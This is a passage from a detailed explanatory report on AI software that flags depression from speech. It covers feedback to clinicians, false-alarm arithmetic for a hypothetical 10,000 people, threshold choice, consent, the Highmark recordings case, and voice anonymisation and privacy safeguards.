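An earlier German study had more encouraging results in heart patients. *Depression screening with patient-targeted feedback in cardiology* (Brettschneider, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2017) describes how every patient's doctor got a report with a traffic light, orange for moderate depression and red for severe. Half the patients also got their own result, an information sheet and the contact details of a clinic. Kreis and colleagues put the chance that this extra feedback was cost-effective at about 80%. They suggest that feedback may work better in groups with a known risk of depression than in everyone who visits a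 doctor.

The flag should go to a clinician first, mainly because a clinician can find out whether it is right. The person should learn of it too, preferably when the clinician talks to them to check it. GET.FEEDBACK.GP ruled out telling only the patient on ethical grounds, but a phone app without a clinic behind it would do that. A patient who fills in a PHQ-9 in a waiting room sees the doctor minutes later, whereas passive monitoring can flag someone during a call about a bill on a Saturday night, when nobody is there to read the flag.

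A relative who receives a flag might notice that the speaker has stopped going out and persuade them to make an appointment. But relatives can't check whether a flag is correct, and a controlling husband or an angry parent may be the reason someone is miserable. If software sends flags to relatives at all, it should send them only to a relative the speaker has chosen in advance and can remove without explanation.

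A depression score doesn't show whether someone is in immediate danger, which is what emergency services need to know. Most depressed people are not about to harm themselves. The US Preventive Services Task Force finds too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk, even with questionnaires designed to detect it. The only trial it found had 443 participants and showed no clear effect of screening on suicidal thoughts after two weeks.

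The DISCOVER trial had a more sensible trigger for urgent help. Anyone who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days saw a screen with crisis contacts, whichever group they were in. Speech software could similarly pass a call to a trained person when the speaker talks about suicide, which doesn't require estimating whether they are depressed.

### The missing trials of speech-based flags

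*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies. Only one was a randomised trial, and it used voice as a secondary measure. Three studies collected speech passively. Two of these analysed the phone calls of people with bipolar disorder, and the other used a wrist device to detect speech in older people with depression. None of the studies tested background voice monitoring in routine care. The review didn't search specifically for trials of flagging people, so it could have missed one.

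The health-plan study by Karlin and colleagues can't show what happens after someone is flagged, because it used old recordings and nobody's care depended on the result. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, published in 2026, describes another measurement project, which will analyse speech in medical interviews to support diagnosis and monitoring.

Results from questionnaires may overstate the benefit of speech software. Its flags are less accurate, so more of the follow-up would go to people who aren't depressed. A doctor with a speech score also has only a number to explain, without the patient's own PHQ-9 answers to start from ("you said you're hardly sleeping"). And people who phone about a bill don't expect a result about their mood, as people who fill in a questionnaire do. The questionnaire results could also understate the benefit, if the software found people like Tom whom questionnaires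 miss and who have more to learn from a flag.

A trial could settle much of this. Researchers would run the software on consenting participants' calls or visits and pass on the flags for a random half of the people flagged. After six months, interviewers who didn't know whose flags had been passed on would assess both halves for depression, and the researchers would count treatments and appointments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in GET.FEEDBACK.GP, they would need results from about 600 flagged people in each group, more than twice as many as that trial had.

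## Counting missed cases and false alarms and setting the threshold

Without such a trial, a clinic can still use a speech test's sensitivity and specificity, along with the prevalence of depression, to estimate how many depressed people the test would find and how many false alarms it would raise. But the published figures measure how well the software predicts a questionnaire result, while the clinic wants to find depression.

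### One test for 10,000 people

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 800 (8%) are depressed and 9,200 are not. That rate is close to the share of US adults who have a depressive episode in a given year, and to the 10% of participants with major depression in the studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled.

In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Kintsugi's earlier voice software had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. Taken at face value, these figures mean it would find about 570 of the 800 depressed people and miss 230. It would also wrongly flag about 2,440 of the other 9,200, so only 19% of its flags would be correct.

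Sampling error makes little difference to this result. False alarms range from about 2,250 to 2,620 across the confidence interval for specificity. Prevalence matters more. If 4% of the group were depressed instead of 8%, only 10% of the flags would be correct.

### Correcting for the questionnaire's errors

The Kintsugi study counted people as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a cutoff with a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% against clinicians' interviews. To estimate how accurate the software would be against interviews, one has to assume how often it and the questionnaire are wrong about the same people.

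A simple assumption is that the software's errors depend only on the questionnaire result. It then flags 71.3% of people who score 10 or more, whether or not they are depressed, and 26.5% of people who score lower. That divides the 10,000 into four groups:

| Group | People | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 680 | 71.3% | 485 |
| Depressed, PHQ-9 below 10 | 120 | 26.5% | 32 |
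| Not depressed, PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 1,380 | 71.3% | 984 |
| Not depressed, PHQ-9 below 10 | 7,820 | 26.5% | 2,072 |

The corrected accuracy follows from adding up the groups:

sensitivity = (0.85 × 0.713) + (0.15 × 0.265) = 0.646

false alarm rate = (0.15 × 0.713) + (0.85 × 0.265) = 0.332

Sensitivity is therefore about 65%, and specificity is about 67%. The software correctly flags 517 depressed people, misses 283 and raises 3,056 false alarms. A flag raises the probability that someone is depressed from 8% to 14%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 4%.

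### Giving a questionnaire to everyone flagged

A clinic could give the PHQ-9 to the 3,573 people the software flags and follow up only with those who score 10 or more. Based on the table, that would leave 485 depressed people and 984 false alarms, so 33% of the remaining flags would be correct.

If all 10,000 people filled in the PHQ-9 and the clinic didn't use the software, the questionnaire would find 680 depressed people and raise 1,380 false alarms. Again, 33% of the flags would be correct. The percentage stays the same because, under the assumption, the software picks out 71.3% of high scorers whether or not they are depressed. The speech step spares 6,427 people the questionnaire but misses 195 cases that the questionnaire alone would have found.

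Testing speech first might still find more cases than sending the PHQ-9 to everyone if many people ignored the questionnaire. If everyone the software flagged filled it in, testing speech first would find more cases whenever fewer than 71% of people replied to the general mailing. But people who ignore a questionnaire from their clinic may also ignore one sent because software flagged their voice. If the two response rates are equal, testing speech first always finds fewer cases.

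The calculation also assumes that the software returns a result for everyone, but in the Kintsugi study it returned none for about a fifth of the test group. If the clinic got no result for the same share of its patients and gave them the PHQ-9 too, it would need about 4,900 questionnaires instead of 3,573. It would find about 525 cases, with 1,066 false alarms.

The two-question PHQ-2 would make a better first step. *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination with the PHQ-9* (Levis, Sun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies that had compared both questionnaires with clinicians' interviews. Giving everyone the PHQ-2, and the full PHQ-9 only to those who scored at least 2 out of 6, had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 87%, and reduced the number of people who had to complete the longer form by 57%.

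Among the 10,000, this would find 656 depressed people and raise 1,196 false alarms. About 3,760 people would go on to the full PHQ-9, slightly more than after the speech test. They would have only seven questions left to answer, because the first two are the PHQ-2. The clinic would ask about 14,000 more questions than with speech software, or 1.4 per person, and find 171 more cases.

The opposite design gives everyone the PHQ-9 and also follows up anyone the software flags, to try to find people like Tom, who is depressed but scores low. Under the assumption, the software adds 32 cases and 2,072 false alarms, or about 65 false alarms for each extra case. Among the low scorers, it is no better at finding cases than picking people at random.

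### What would break the assumption

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the software's errors follow the questionnaire's. The usual statistical correction assumes instead that the test and the reference standard make unrelated errors. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formulas and applies them to an invented test with an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. Correcting for an imperfect reference standard raises these to 91% and 86%.

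They rise because some of the test's apparent errors are errors in the reference standard. Of the 3,536 people who got a verdict in the Kintsugi study, about 1,610 had high PHQ-9 scores. If the PHQ-9 had its usual accuracy, about 300 of those high scorers weren't depressed. When the software correctly left one of those 300 people unflagged, the study counted that as an error.

Applying the usual correction to Kintsugi's figures gives a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 81%. Among the 10,000, the software would find 666 cases and raise about 1,725 false alarms. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, adding a PHQ-9 for everyone flagged would leave 566 cases and only 259 false alarms, so 69% of the remaining flags would be correct instead of 33%.

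The published figures fit both assumptions equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Unrelated errors seem unlikely because the software learned from PHQ-9 scores and may have learned to miss the same people the questionnaire misses. Pain and bad sleep can also both raise a questionnaire score and make someone sound tired. *MetaBayesDTA*, a paper on software for pooling studies of test accuracy, notes that researchers don't usually consider the assumption of unrelated errors reasonable in clinical practice.

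A test can look much better than it is if it tends to make the same errors as the reference standard it is measured against. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of a test with a true sensitivity of 80%, measured against a reference that misses half of all cases. If the errors of the test and the reference are unrelated, the measured sensitivity is also 80%. If they have a moderate correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease, it rises to 96%. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tried the usual corrections on simulated data and found that they failed when errors were clearly correlated.

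But the assumption used for the 10,000 probably underestimates the software's accuracy. It treats everyone who scores 10 or more as alike, although depressed people tend to score higher within that group. Negeri and colleagues' figures imply that about 61% of the depressed people in the group score 15 or more, compared with about 27% of those without depression. If the software is more likely to flag people with severe symptoms, it will flag a larger share of the depressed people than the assumption implies.

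Weak evidence also suggests that speech reveals distress the questionnaire doesn't capture. When Wiley and colleagues ran the newer Kintsugi model on recordings of pregnant women, women with higher model scores tended to score higher on the modified Edinburgh depression scale, even after the researchers accounted for the PHQ-8. The correlation was only 0.28, the analysis of 136 women was unplanned, and the comparison was with another questionnaire rather than an interview.

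A fairly small study could show which assumption is closer to the truth. Researchers would interview people who score 10 or more on the questionnaire and compare how often the software flags those who are depressed and those who aren't. If the software's errors follow the questionnaire's, it should flag about 71% of both groups. If the errors are unrelated, it should flag about 83% of the depressed people and 19% of the others. A few dozen people in each group would be enough to tell these results apart. Sikorski and colleagues report interviews with 514 high scorers who were depressed and 306 who weren't in the German trial of online feedback, but the trial didn't test speech software.

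Diagnoses from interviews can be wrong too. Kintsugi mentions a kappa of 0.28 for the structured interview it used as its standard, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The figure probably comes from the DSM-5 field trials, in which two clinicians interviewed the same patients without a structured script, so it may understate the reliability of structured interviews. Still, a test can't closely match interview diagnoses if interviewers often disagree with each other.

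### Testing the same people every week

A phone app or smart speaker could test people every week, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. Imagine much better software that has a specificity of 95% each week. In the first week, it wrongly flags 460 of the 9,200 people who aren't depressed. If its errors were independent from week to week, like rolls of a die, a healthy person's chance of getting through 12 weeks without a flag would be

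0.95^12 = 0.54

The software would therefore flag the other 46%, or about 4,230 people, at least once. Over a year, it would flag 93%. With the corrected specificity of 67%, it would flag 99% within 12 weeks. To flag only 5% in 12 weeks, it would need a weekly specificity of about 99.6%.

After a few weeks of weekly testing, staff will already know about many of the people who were depressed at the start, so the software will mainly have to detect new episodes. If ten of the 9,200 become depressed in a given week and the software finds seven of them, it will also raise roughly 460 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of that week's flags on people not already known to be depressed will be correct.

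Real errors are not independent, because many of their causes, such as a naturally flat voice, stay the same from week to week. Sex and age are also stable, and Kintsugi's earlier software raised false alarms about twice as often for women as for men, and about twice as often for people under 60 as for older people. Wiley and colleagues also trained their own model, and on other researchers' interviews its score predicted the speaker's sex better than it predicted depression.

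There seems to be no published study of how often speech software repeats its errors, but a cancer test shows how large the effect can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024), by Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, uses data on people who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test correctly cleared 90.1% of those without cancer. If errors on the two tests were independent, 81.1% would have been clear on both, but 86.4% were. The correlation between the two results in people without cancer was 0.48.

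Speech software could have a similar correlation if, because of their voices, it flagged 4% of healthy people in four weeks out of five and the rest in just under 2% of weeks. Its weekly specificity would still be 95%, but over 12 weeks it would flag nearly a quarter of healthy people instead of 46%.

The total number of false alarms would still be about 5,520 over the 12 weeks, but they would fall more heavily on the same people. If Ruth has one of those voices, she might get ten calls from a nurse in three months while her neighbour gets none. The clinic could ignore further flags once the nurse has established that Ruth is well, but then the software couldn't alert anyone if she became depressed later.

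Repeated errors also make a second speech test a poor way to check the first. If errors were independent, requiring flags in two successive weeks would cut the 460 false alarms to 23. If the software always flagged the same 460 people, this requirement would remove none of them. The same applies to missed cases. In the stool data, the first test missed one of ten cancers, and the second test missed the same one. A questionnaire or a conversation is a better check because it is less likely to go wrong for the same reason.

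Personal baselines like IHearYou's should remove some of these repeated errors, but not those caused by a cold that lasts a fortnight.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold finds more depressed people but also causes more false alarms. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* describes a threshold chosen to keep both missed cases and false alarms low, and says that clinics could adjust it to their needs. To adjust it sensibly, a clinic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case.

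Let *B* be the benefit of flagging a depressed person, compared with not flagging them, and let *H* be the harm of flagging someone who isn't depressed. If a person's probability of being depressed is *p*, flagging them does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If finding a case is worth ten false alarms, the clinic should flag anyone whose probability of depression is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is worth only three, the threshold rises to 1/4, or 25%. *B* already includes the harm of missing a case, so the clinic shouldn't count that harm again.

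The rule requires a real probability, which a software score may not be. Kintsugi's earlier software flagged people who scored above 0.5631 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if that score were an accurate probability for the study's volunteers, about 45% of whom had high PHQ-9 scores, it would be far too high for a group in which 8% did. A probability of 0.5631 corresponds to odds of 1.29 to 1, compared with 0.82 to 1 for the volunteers overall, so a score at the threshold raises the odds by a factor of about 1.6. Raising the odds by the same factor in the group with 8% prevalence gives a probability of about 12%. Flagging someone at that probability makes sense only if finding one case is worth at least seven false alarms.

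That 12% is the probability of depression for someone who only just gets flagged. The average flagged person is more likely than that to be depressed, so a clinic that looks only at the share of correct flags may set its threshold too low.

The PHQ-9 figures show how the best threshold depends on the clinic's priorities. Negeri and colleagues say a cutoff should ideally reflect the expected benefits, costs and harms. The table applies the rule to their sensitivity and specificity estimates at each cutoff from 5 to 15, again for 10,000 people, 800 of them depressed.

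| False alarms acceptable per case found | Best PHQ-9 cutoff | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 536 | 644 |
| 6 | 11 | 648 | 1,104 |
| 10 | 10 | 680 | 1,380 |
| 20 | 9 | 712 | 1,840 |

The differences between neighbouring cutoffs are small, so a clinic shouldn't worry much about choosing 10 or 11. A supplier of speech-monitoring software should be able to provide the same kind of table, preferably with the software's results measured against interviews.

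*Net benefit* puts cases found and false alarms on one scale, which makes it possible to compare whole designs:

net benefit = cases found − (false alarms × *H* / *B*)

A net benefit of 200 is equivalent to finding 200 cases with no false alarms, and doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. The corrected speech test finds 517 cases and raises 3,056 false alarms, or 5.9 per case found. It is therefore better than doing nothing only if the clinic would accept about six false alarms for each case found.

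| Design | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit if a case is worth 10 false alarms | Net benefit if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 800 | 9,200 | −120 | −2,267 |
| Speech, errors follow the PHQ-9 | 517 | 3,056 | 211 | −502 |
| Speech, unrelated errors | 666 | 1,725 | 494 | 91 |
| Speech then PHQ-9, errors follow the PHQ-9 | 485 | 984 | 386 | 157 |
| Speech then PHQ-9, unrelated errors | 566 | 259 | 540 | 480 |
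| PHQ-9 for everyone | 680 | 1,380 | 542 | 220 |
| PHQ-2 then PHQ-9 | 656 | 1,196 | 536 | 257 |

Doing better than no screening is a weak standard when a questionnaire is available. If everyone answers it, the PHQ-9 finds more cases than the speech test alone and raises fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice however much the clinic values finding a case. This holds under either assumption about the software's errors.

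Using speech before the PHQ-9 is harder to judge. If the software tends to make the same errors as the questionnaire, this approach does worse than the questionnaires alone. If the errors are unrelated, it does about as well when a case is worth ten false alarms and much better when a case is worth three. At three, its net benefit is 480, compared with 321 for raising the PHQ-9's cutoff to 13. A supplier whose software adds independent information therefore has a good reason to pay for the interviews that would prove it.

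The benefit of finding a case depends on the help that follows. In the earlier illustration, which used invented drop-out figures, 100 correct flags led to two or three extra recoveries. At that rate, finding the 517 cases would lead to between 10 and 15 extra recoveries. With six false alarms per case, there would be 200 to 300 false alarms for each extra recovery. If each flag took 20 minutes to check, staff would spend about 1,190 hours checking them all.

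These figures also leave out what it costs all 10,000 people to have software analyse their conversations, a cost that the questionnaires don't impose.

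## Obtaining consent and protecting the recordings

Unlike a questionnaire, passive monitoring gives people no obvious moment to refuse unless the operator creates one. Consent is valid only if people know that software will use their speech to estimate whether they are depressed, and know who will get the result. They must also be able to refuse without losing the service they came for, and to change their minds later.

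### Telling people about the inference

A caller who stays on the line after hearing that the company records its calls has arguably agreed to be recorded, but the message gives them no reason to expect a depression score. An adequate message might be: "With your permission, software will analyse how you speak and what you say on this call to estimate whether you might be depressed. A nurse will see the result. If you say no, we will help you in exactly the same way." It takes less than 20 seconds to read. It mentions words as well as voice because software that supposedly ignores what people say may still be affected by it, as the open Kintsugi model shows.

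Some callers refuse when openly asked for consent. Kintsugi's Grace Chang told Axios in 2022 that patients had to consent to having their voices analysed for health screening, and that about 80% did (*"Voice biomarker" tech analyzes your voice for signs of depression*). If that is right, refusals reduce coverage about as much as the software's own failures, since Kintsugi's earlier model gave no clear answer for about a fifth of people.

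In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important for healthcare providers to tell them when AI is used in their care. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self censor* (2026) covers software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Among the patients surveyed, 98.1% thought it very important to know who could access the recordings, and many wanted a clear way to opt out.

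The title of that article suggests that patients may say less about mental and sexual health when they know software is listening. Telling patients about the software could therefore make it harder for a doctor to find depression by asking. Keeping it secret would avoid this only until patients found out, and they might then trust the clinic even less.

### Refusing and withdrawing

Patients who depend on a clinic with a long waiting list may agree to monitoring because they worry that refusing will mark them as difficult. The clinic can promise that their care won't change, but they have to be able to believe it. The clinic can help by offering a questionnaire instead and hiding each patient's choice from the people who decide on treatment. Monitoring should also be off until the patient agrees, because people with little energy are unlikely to fill in an opt-out form. Telling callers to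 hang up if they object gives no choice to anyone who needs the service.

A clinic can count refusals to get some idea of whether patients feel free to refuse. If a fifth of Kintsugi's callers refuse and almost none of the clinic's patients do, the clinic should find out why.

Withdrawal has to cover data already collected as well as future calls. The operator may hold a recording, a transcript, voice measurements and a score, and its supplier may have copies. Roque and Felt (2025), in *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*, asked 1,489 US adults what control they would expect over data they gave to a study. About 70% wanted to be able to delete everything, 65% to delete particular kinds of data and 44% to delete a particular moment. Ruth, for example, might want to delete only her husband's remark about the shelf.

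Before people consent, they should be told that some effects of monitoring are hard to undo. A clinic may have to keep a depression flag that led a doctor to prescribe treatment, and a company can't easily remove one person's influence from a model it has already trained.

Asking for consent once may not be enough either. A patient interviewed for *Smartphone-Based Self-Monitoring in First Episode Psychosis* wanted staff to ask each time they looked at the app's results, because "consent can change, you know, over time".

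### Teenagers, severe episodes and bystanders

A parent's consent may be legally sufficient for a 15-year-old, but the software will analyse the teenager's conversations. In a role-play exercise described in *Data sharing in the age of predictive psychiatry*, 97.5% of the adolescents agreed to share some personal data for a test predicting mental health problems. On average, 69.5% would share psychosocial data, but only 30.7% would share digital data. So a teenager who is willing to answer questions about her mood may still object to monitoring. The operator should get her agreement as well as her parents', and tell her beforehand what her parents will learn.

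People with depression can usually still make decisions, but a severe episode can make it hard to weigh information or believe that a choice matters. Someone at risk of relapse can decide while they are well whether to use monitoring, who is told if it flags possible depression, and what that person may do in response.

A patient's request to stop monitoring should take effect even during a depressive episode. This case is harder because monitoring would be most useful then, which is some reason to uphold the patient's earlier decision to be monitored. But software that a patient cannot switch off is surveillance, and a clinician who hears the request can simply ask how the patient is.

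Fear of how clinicians might respond can also make people reluctant to share their data. Many of the people with bipolar disorder in *Improving the Utility, Safety, and Ethical Use of a Passive Mood-Tracking App* did not want professionals to see their mood data in real time, fearing overreaction and coercion. Most would share it afterwards to help with diagnosis or treatment. An app could let patients keep their results and bring them to appointments, but then clinicians would not learn of a relapse between appointments.

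Bystanders are the hardest case, because a patient can't consent for her husband or anyone else in the room. In *Patient Willingness to Consent to Mobile Phone Data Collection*, Di Matteo, Fine and colleagues (2018) asked patients whether an app could listen for words spoken by them "or anyone else present".

Software can discard a bystander's speech only after capturing and analysing it to work out whose it is, and speaker separation sometimes fails. The software could learn the husband's voice to exclude him more reliably, but it would then have to store a voice profile of someone who never wanted to be involved.

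Everyone living with an always-on device would have to agree to it, and guests would need a visible signal and an off switch. Even so, a friend who comes round to talk about her divorce may not notice the device, so it probably isn't possible to get valid consent from everyone whose speech is picked up. The best safeguard is to analyse speech on the device and, within seconds, delete the speech of anyone who isn't being monitored for depression.

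### The Highmark calls

The health-plan study by Karlin and colleagues shows that real cases can be hard to judge. Highmark Health had recorded the calls between January 2019 and January 2023, and the members had agreed to recording for "quality and training purposes". The institutional review board of Allegheny Health Network, which belongs to Highmark, classed the study as quality improvement, so it was exempt from the board's continuing oversight. A Highmark data governance committee also approved it.

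This was arguably enough. Members knew about the recording, and all of them had answered the PHQ-9 aloud during the call, so the software was predicting depression scores the health plan already had. Its predictions did not affect anyone's care. Checking whether a tool can detect depression could plausibly count as "quality". Asking for permission years later would have reached only some members, perhaps fewer of the most depressed, which would have made the results less reliable. Roque and Felt's respondents were mostly comfortable with researchers using their data to develop algorithms, although they were imagining a study they had chosen to join.

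The first objection is that most callers would take "training" to mean training staff. Highmark sent the recordings to an outside company, Ellipsis Health, which used most of them to refine its commercial software. The recordings still contained identifying details when Highmark sent them, and Ellipsis removed those details afterwards. The accompanying data included each member's age, sex and zip code. Highmark also sent some calls with minors by mistake, which the researchers later removed. The paper describes no way for members to object.

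The case managers were recorded too, and the software read their side of the conversation, but the paper mentions only the members' consent.

The second argument is right about consent. Members had agreed to be recorded, but not to have a company estimate their depression from the recordings. The board decided how much oversight the study needed, but its decision didn't establish what callers had understood. A study of old records may still be defensible without consent if it affects nobody's care, could help many people, and has good safeguards. The safeguards here could have been better, since Highmark could have removed the identifying details before sending anything.

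That defence doesn't apply to live monitoring, because most callers would not have just answered a depression questionnaire. The software would give the health plan new information about them, and somebody might act on it. A live service can also ask callers for consent at the start of the call, as Kintsugi did.

### Why an inferred diagnosis is a separate harm

Ruth phoned about a bill, and her health plan now has a record suggesting that she is depressed. She never gave it that information, though nobody stole or leaked anything and the system worked as its designers intended. If she doesn't know about the record, she can't explain about the shelf. If the software is right, the health plan may know she is depressed before her husband does, or before she has admitted it to herself.

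This harm is hard to separate from the benefit. A questionnaire lets people keep their symptoms to themselves. Software that detects depression in people who don't report their symptoms would help Tom, who hasn't realised that he is depressed, but it would also expose someone who knows they are depressed and has decided not to tell anyone.

People don't expect a nurse to ask permission before noticing that a caller sounds low. The nurse can ask the caller what is wrong and will probably forget about it if the problem is minor. Software, however, can score every caller and store the results in a database, where other people can find them years later.

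*The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives* (Nicholas, Shilton and colleagues, 2019) draws on contextual integrity, a theory that ties people's expectations of privacy to the setting, the kind of information and who receives it. On this view, turning a billing call into a mental health assessment can violate Ruth's privacy even if the health plan never shares the result.

A wrong score can do harm too. At the usual prevalence of depression, most people flagged would not be depressed, but anyone reading their records might assume they were. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) lists psychological harm, damage to reputation and loss of autonomy among the risks to workers from software that infers their emotions.

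Patients also seem to dislike having AI deliver a diagnosis. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, only 24.6% of 500 patients were comfortable with AI, rather than a professional, telling someone that they have clinical depression.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that people are wary of open microphones. Di Matteo and colleagues questioned 82 patients at a Toronto clinic for mood and anxiety disorders. Of those who answered, 41% would install an app to help their doctor with diagnosis or treatment, and another 43% might. But only 19% would let it analyse sound from their surroundings in any way useful for their mental health, even with an assurance that no human would listen. Another 31% might, and 50% would not. By comparison, 35% would share their location.

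More people (58%) refused to let the app even judge whether their surroundings were loud or quiet. They may have objected to the microphone more than to any particular analysis. If so, promising to ignore their words would not reassure them much.

These figures are far below the 80% that Chang reported, but Kintsugi asked about one call, often with a nurse on the line, while the Toronto survey was about recording throughout the day. Chang's figure also comes from a company selling the software, and some callers may have agreed just to get on with the call.

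Acceptance also depends on who receives the result. Nicholas and colleagues asked 211 adults about sharing data from their phones. For data on mood, 82% were comfortable sharing with their doctor, 72% with their electronic health record and 51% with family members. All 211 had already joined a study that collected data from their phones, so the general public would probably be less willing. In Roque and Felt's survey, only 30% were interested in being able to share their research data with insurers, and about a quarter with caregivers.

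People with serious mental illness are divided as well. In *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, 42.7% of participants were comfortable with university researchers collecting data passively, 23.6% were uncomfortable, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

None of these surveys described software that estimates depression from ordinary conversations. A clinic would learn more by showing a few dozen of its own patients the exact message it plans to use, including who gets the result.

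### Collecting less and keeping it on the device

An operator can limit how much speech could leak by recording only people who have agreed, keeping only their side of the call and stopping once the software has enough speech. The open Kintsugi model can work with 30 seconds, so there may be little reason to keep an hour. A shorter sample may make the result less accurate, however, and a supplier should be able to show by how much.

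The operator can also keep only the sound or only the words. Judging by Lu and colleagues' results, using only sound would lower the AUC by about 0.05 compared with using only words, and perhaps by more compared with using both. Dropping the words would keep the content of conversations private, but the voice could still identify the speaker. A transcript omits the voice but still contains everything the person said.

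A phone or home computer can process speech without sending recordings to a company's servers, where a single break-in could expose thousands of people. IHearYou, the home system by Länzlinger and colleagues, is designed to send out only combined scores and data that don't identify anyone. But its local database stores individual voice measurements alongside the symptom scores, and a dashboard displays results. A controlling partner who can open the laptop could see this information, and may be a greater danger to the speaker than a hacker.

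A model should give the same score on a phone as on a server, but accuracy falls if the model has to be smaller or use less information. Länzlinger and colleagues limited their system to sound partly because programs that combine several kinds of data usually need more computing power than a home device has. They haven't measured how much this reduces accuracy.

Deleting the audio after scoring doesn't change the score, but it makes mistakes like the one about Ruth harder to find. A sensible compromise is to delete unflagged calls at once and keep flagged ones until a clinician has checked them, for a few weeks at most.

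### Disguising the voice

Researchers who need to keep or share recordings can disguise the voices. The simplest method is to raise or lower the pitch. Voice conversion uses a neural network to replace the speaker's voice with another while keeping the timing. Resynthesis transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the transcript, which removes the original voice, intonation and pauses.

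Researchers test a voice disguise by having software judge whether two recordings come from the same person. The *equal error rate* is the software's error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. At 0% the software always recognises the speaker, and at 50% it does no better than chance.

In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five disguises on 14 clinical tasks, three of which involved detecting depression. The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity for three of the disguises on the depression tasks, where 50% is chance.

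| Disguise | Chinese recordings | Italian interviews | Italian reading aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 85% | 70% |
| Changed pitch | 79% | 85% | 64% |
| Voice conversion | 77% | 77% | 72% |
| Resynthesis | 84% | 90% | 52% |

These groups were small, with 52 Chinese and 118 Italian speakers, so differences of a few points mean little. In the table, only the losses from voice conversion on the interviews and resynthesis on the reading task were statistically significant. Resynthesis keeps only the words, which contain no information about depression when everyone reads the same text. In the interviews, resynthesis caused no loss, so the words alone were enough for the classifier.

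An operator may therefore be able to hide a speaker's voice in ordinary conversation without losing much accuracy. But what Ruth says about her husband and his shelf could still identify her to anyone who knows the couple.

Cui and colleagues also built a program, CASA, which tries different disguises until one meets its targets for both privacy and accuracy. It succeeded on all 14 tasks, while the best single method succeeded on eight. Some of this advantage comes from making several attempts, and on small test sets a disguise can meet the targets by luck.

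CASA's privacy target was also lenient, at an equal error rate of 20%. At that rate, someone comparing a disguised recording with 10,000 known voices would get about 2,000 false matches, making the speaker hard to pick out, but someone who already knew the speaker was one of five colleagues would get only about one false match. CASA usually did better than its target, with an average error rate of 34% against an attacker trained on speech that CASA had disguised.

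Hiding names, addresses and phone numbers takes a separate step. On calls to a psychological crisis line, CASA found these details with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.57 for an older method, so it still missed some or removed too much. Masking the details did not significantly reduce accuracy.

*Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, which used recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents to detect suicide risk rather than depression. Accuracy was 70.2% with the original voices, 68.0% with the best disguise and 69.2% when the researchers combined the results from two disguises. The test group had only about 120 adolescents, so these differences amount to one to three people. Most of the other disguises did significantly worse.

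Speech disguised to hide the speaker's identity can still reveal other traits. In *VoxGuard* (2025), simple classifiers identified accent and gender almost perfectly from disguised speech. Combined with an age and a zip code, those traits could considerably narrow the search for the speaker.

*DiffAnon* (2026) reports that stronger disguises also tend to damage intonation and emotion, which is a particular problem for software that checks for a flat voice. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) tested methods that add a controlled amount of randomness to limit what anyone can learn about the speaker. These methods preserved the words well, but under one of them emotional speech became more neutral as privacy increased. At high privacy settings, two recordings of the same person were no more alike than recordings of different people, so software could not compare someone's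 voice with their own earlier recordings. Giving each speaker one fixed substitute voice avoided both problems, but anyone holding the recordings could then tell which ones came from the same speaker.

### Stored measurements and federated training

The numbers that a speech encoder produces from a recording can help identify the speaker, so they may not be anonymous even if the operator deletes the audio. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tested four general-purpose audio encoders, none of them built specifically to recognise speakers. With the numbers from any of the four, an attacker could pick the right speaker out of five more often than by chance, and could also infer gender. The encoders varied considerably in how much they revealed, so an operator needs to test its own.

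Developers can train a model to ignore who is speaking. In *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026) penalised their model for recognising speakers. This raised its accuracy on the Italian interviews by 2.5%, to 93.2%, so this protection need not reduce accuracy. But it may not remove the speaker's identity, since a model trained in a similar way on DAIC-WOZ could still usually identify the speaker.

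Federated training protects the people whose recordings are used to train the model. The developer sends the model to each phone or hospital, which trains it on local recordings and sends back only the changes to the model, so the recordings aren't collected in one place. A central server averages the changes and sends out an improved model. On the DAIC-WOZ interviews, accuracy was 4% to 6% lower than with ordinary training.

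With federated training, the recordings still exist on each phone or in each hospital, and the model changes sent from there can reveal something about them unless the developer adds further protection. Federated training also doesn't protect Ruth once the finished model is analysing her calls, because the model produces the same score however the developer trained it.

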